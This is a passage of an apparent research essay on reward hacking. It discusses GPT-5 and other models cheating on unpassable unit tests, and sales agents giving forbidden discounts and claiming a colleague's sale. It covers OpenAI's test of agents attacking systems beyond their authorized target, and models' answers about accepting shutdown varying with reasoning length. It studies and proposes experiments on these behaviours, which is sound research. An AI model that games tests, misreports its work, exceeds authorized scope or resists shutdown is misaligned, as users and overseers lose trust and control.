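The model could not both follow the description and pass all the tests, as the loosest prompt required, so a model that passed the tests may just have chosen one of two conflicting instructions. The strict prompt required it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, but GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the repairs, which misunderstanding does not explain well. In the usual setup, the model kept receiving reports of failed tests and requests for another attempt. Most of GPT-5's cheating stopped when it had an approved way to quit, so it may have cheated largely because it had no other way to finish. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

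The sales setting is also ambiguous. Its instructions call the quota the agent's "top priority" and say only to "avoid" large discounts, so an agent could interpret them as allowing one large discount. Invalid sales nearly disappeared when the instructions explicitly forbade them. Recording a colleague's sale as one's own is harder to attribute to a misreading.

Several experiments could help tell the explanations apart:

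| Experiment | If the model searches | If it is a habit | If it misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase reasoning when the flaw is well hidden | Many more exploits | Little change | Little change |
| Use a kind of flaw that never appeared in training | Exploits continue | Far fewer exploits | Depends on the wording |
| Ask the model what the user wants before it starts | Right answer, then an exploit | Right answer, then an exploit | Wrong answer |

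The first experiment would combine the hidden Wordle files with different amounts of reasoning. The second requires knowing what was in the training data, so researchers would probably have to train a model themselves. Researchers could also delete the sentence in a reasoning trace where the model first notices the flaw, then let the model continue. If the model usually stopped exploiting the flaw, the written reasoning was probably helping it find the flaw. If the model exploited the flaw anyway, it may have done so out of habit, or the search may have happened in hidden activations.

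### How much depends on training

Exploit rates seem to vary more between models than with reasoning effort within one model. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models trained mainly with reinforcement learning for reasoning, such as o3, had elevated exploit rates, while the Claude 4.5 models and others with broader training for safety and helpfulness had rates close to zero. Newer Claude models also cheated less on ImpossibleBench than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although more capable models generally cheated more.

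After its agents attacked another company's systems during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is authorized to work on. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is only one test, designed and run by the developer, so Astra might still exploit other kinds of flaws. But the result suggests that a more capable reasoning model isn't necessarily more inclined to cheat, and that training can reduce the tendency as well as create it.

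### Errors in a score and errors in values

Nearly all of this evidence concerns mistakes in an external score, such as a faulty unit test, whereas the argument about AI values concerns mistakes in the evaluator that the AI itself uses to choose. When GPT-5 passes a test by writing an object that compares as equal to any text, it may correctly judge that the code is bad and still submit it, because training made passing tests a strong influence on what it does.

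That would be an error in the model's values, which would give too much weight to passing and too little to what the user wants. It resembles the wrong target in Shah's objection to Turner more than a good target whose flaws a wide search has exploited. More reasoning could then make the model better at achieving the goals it already has without making its values worse. Exploits of external scores are therefore some evidence for ERROR, but little evidence about whether a model's own judgment fails under heavier search.

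Gema and colleagues came closer to testing this when they asked models how they would feel about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 percent. The share rose from 72 to 76 percent for o3 and hardly changed for DeepSeek R1. The question has no external score to exploit, so the change in Sonnet 4 must come from how the model weighs the options. But this was the clearest trend among 15 safety tasks, most of which showed little or no effect, and it concerns what models write about themselves. Sonnet 4 often wrote in its reasoning that the preference might not be real.

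A better test would have a model make real choices without a grader, such as choosing among plans for a charity's budget. Researchers could use the blind comparison suggested earlier, of picks from 10, 100 and 1,000 plans, but let the model choose by its own judgment and vary how long it reasons. If its choices got worse as it considered more plans, while it grew more confident in them, that would be evidence that SELECTION operates on a model's own values.
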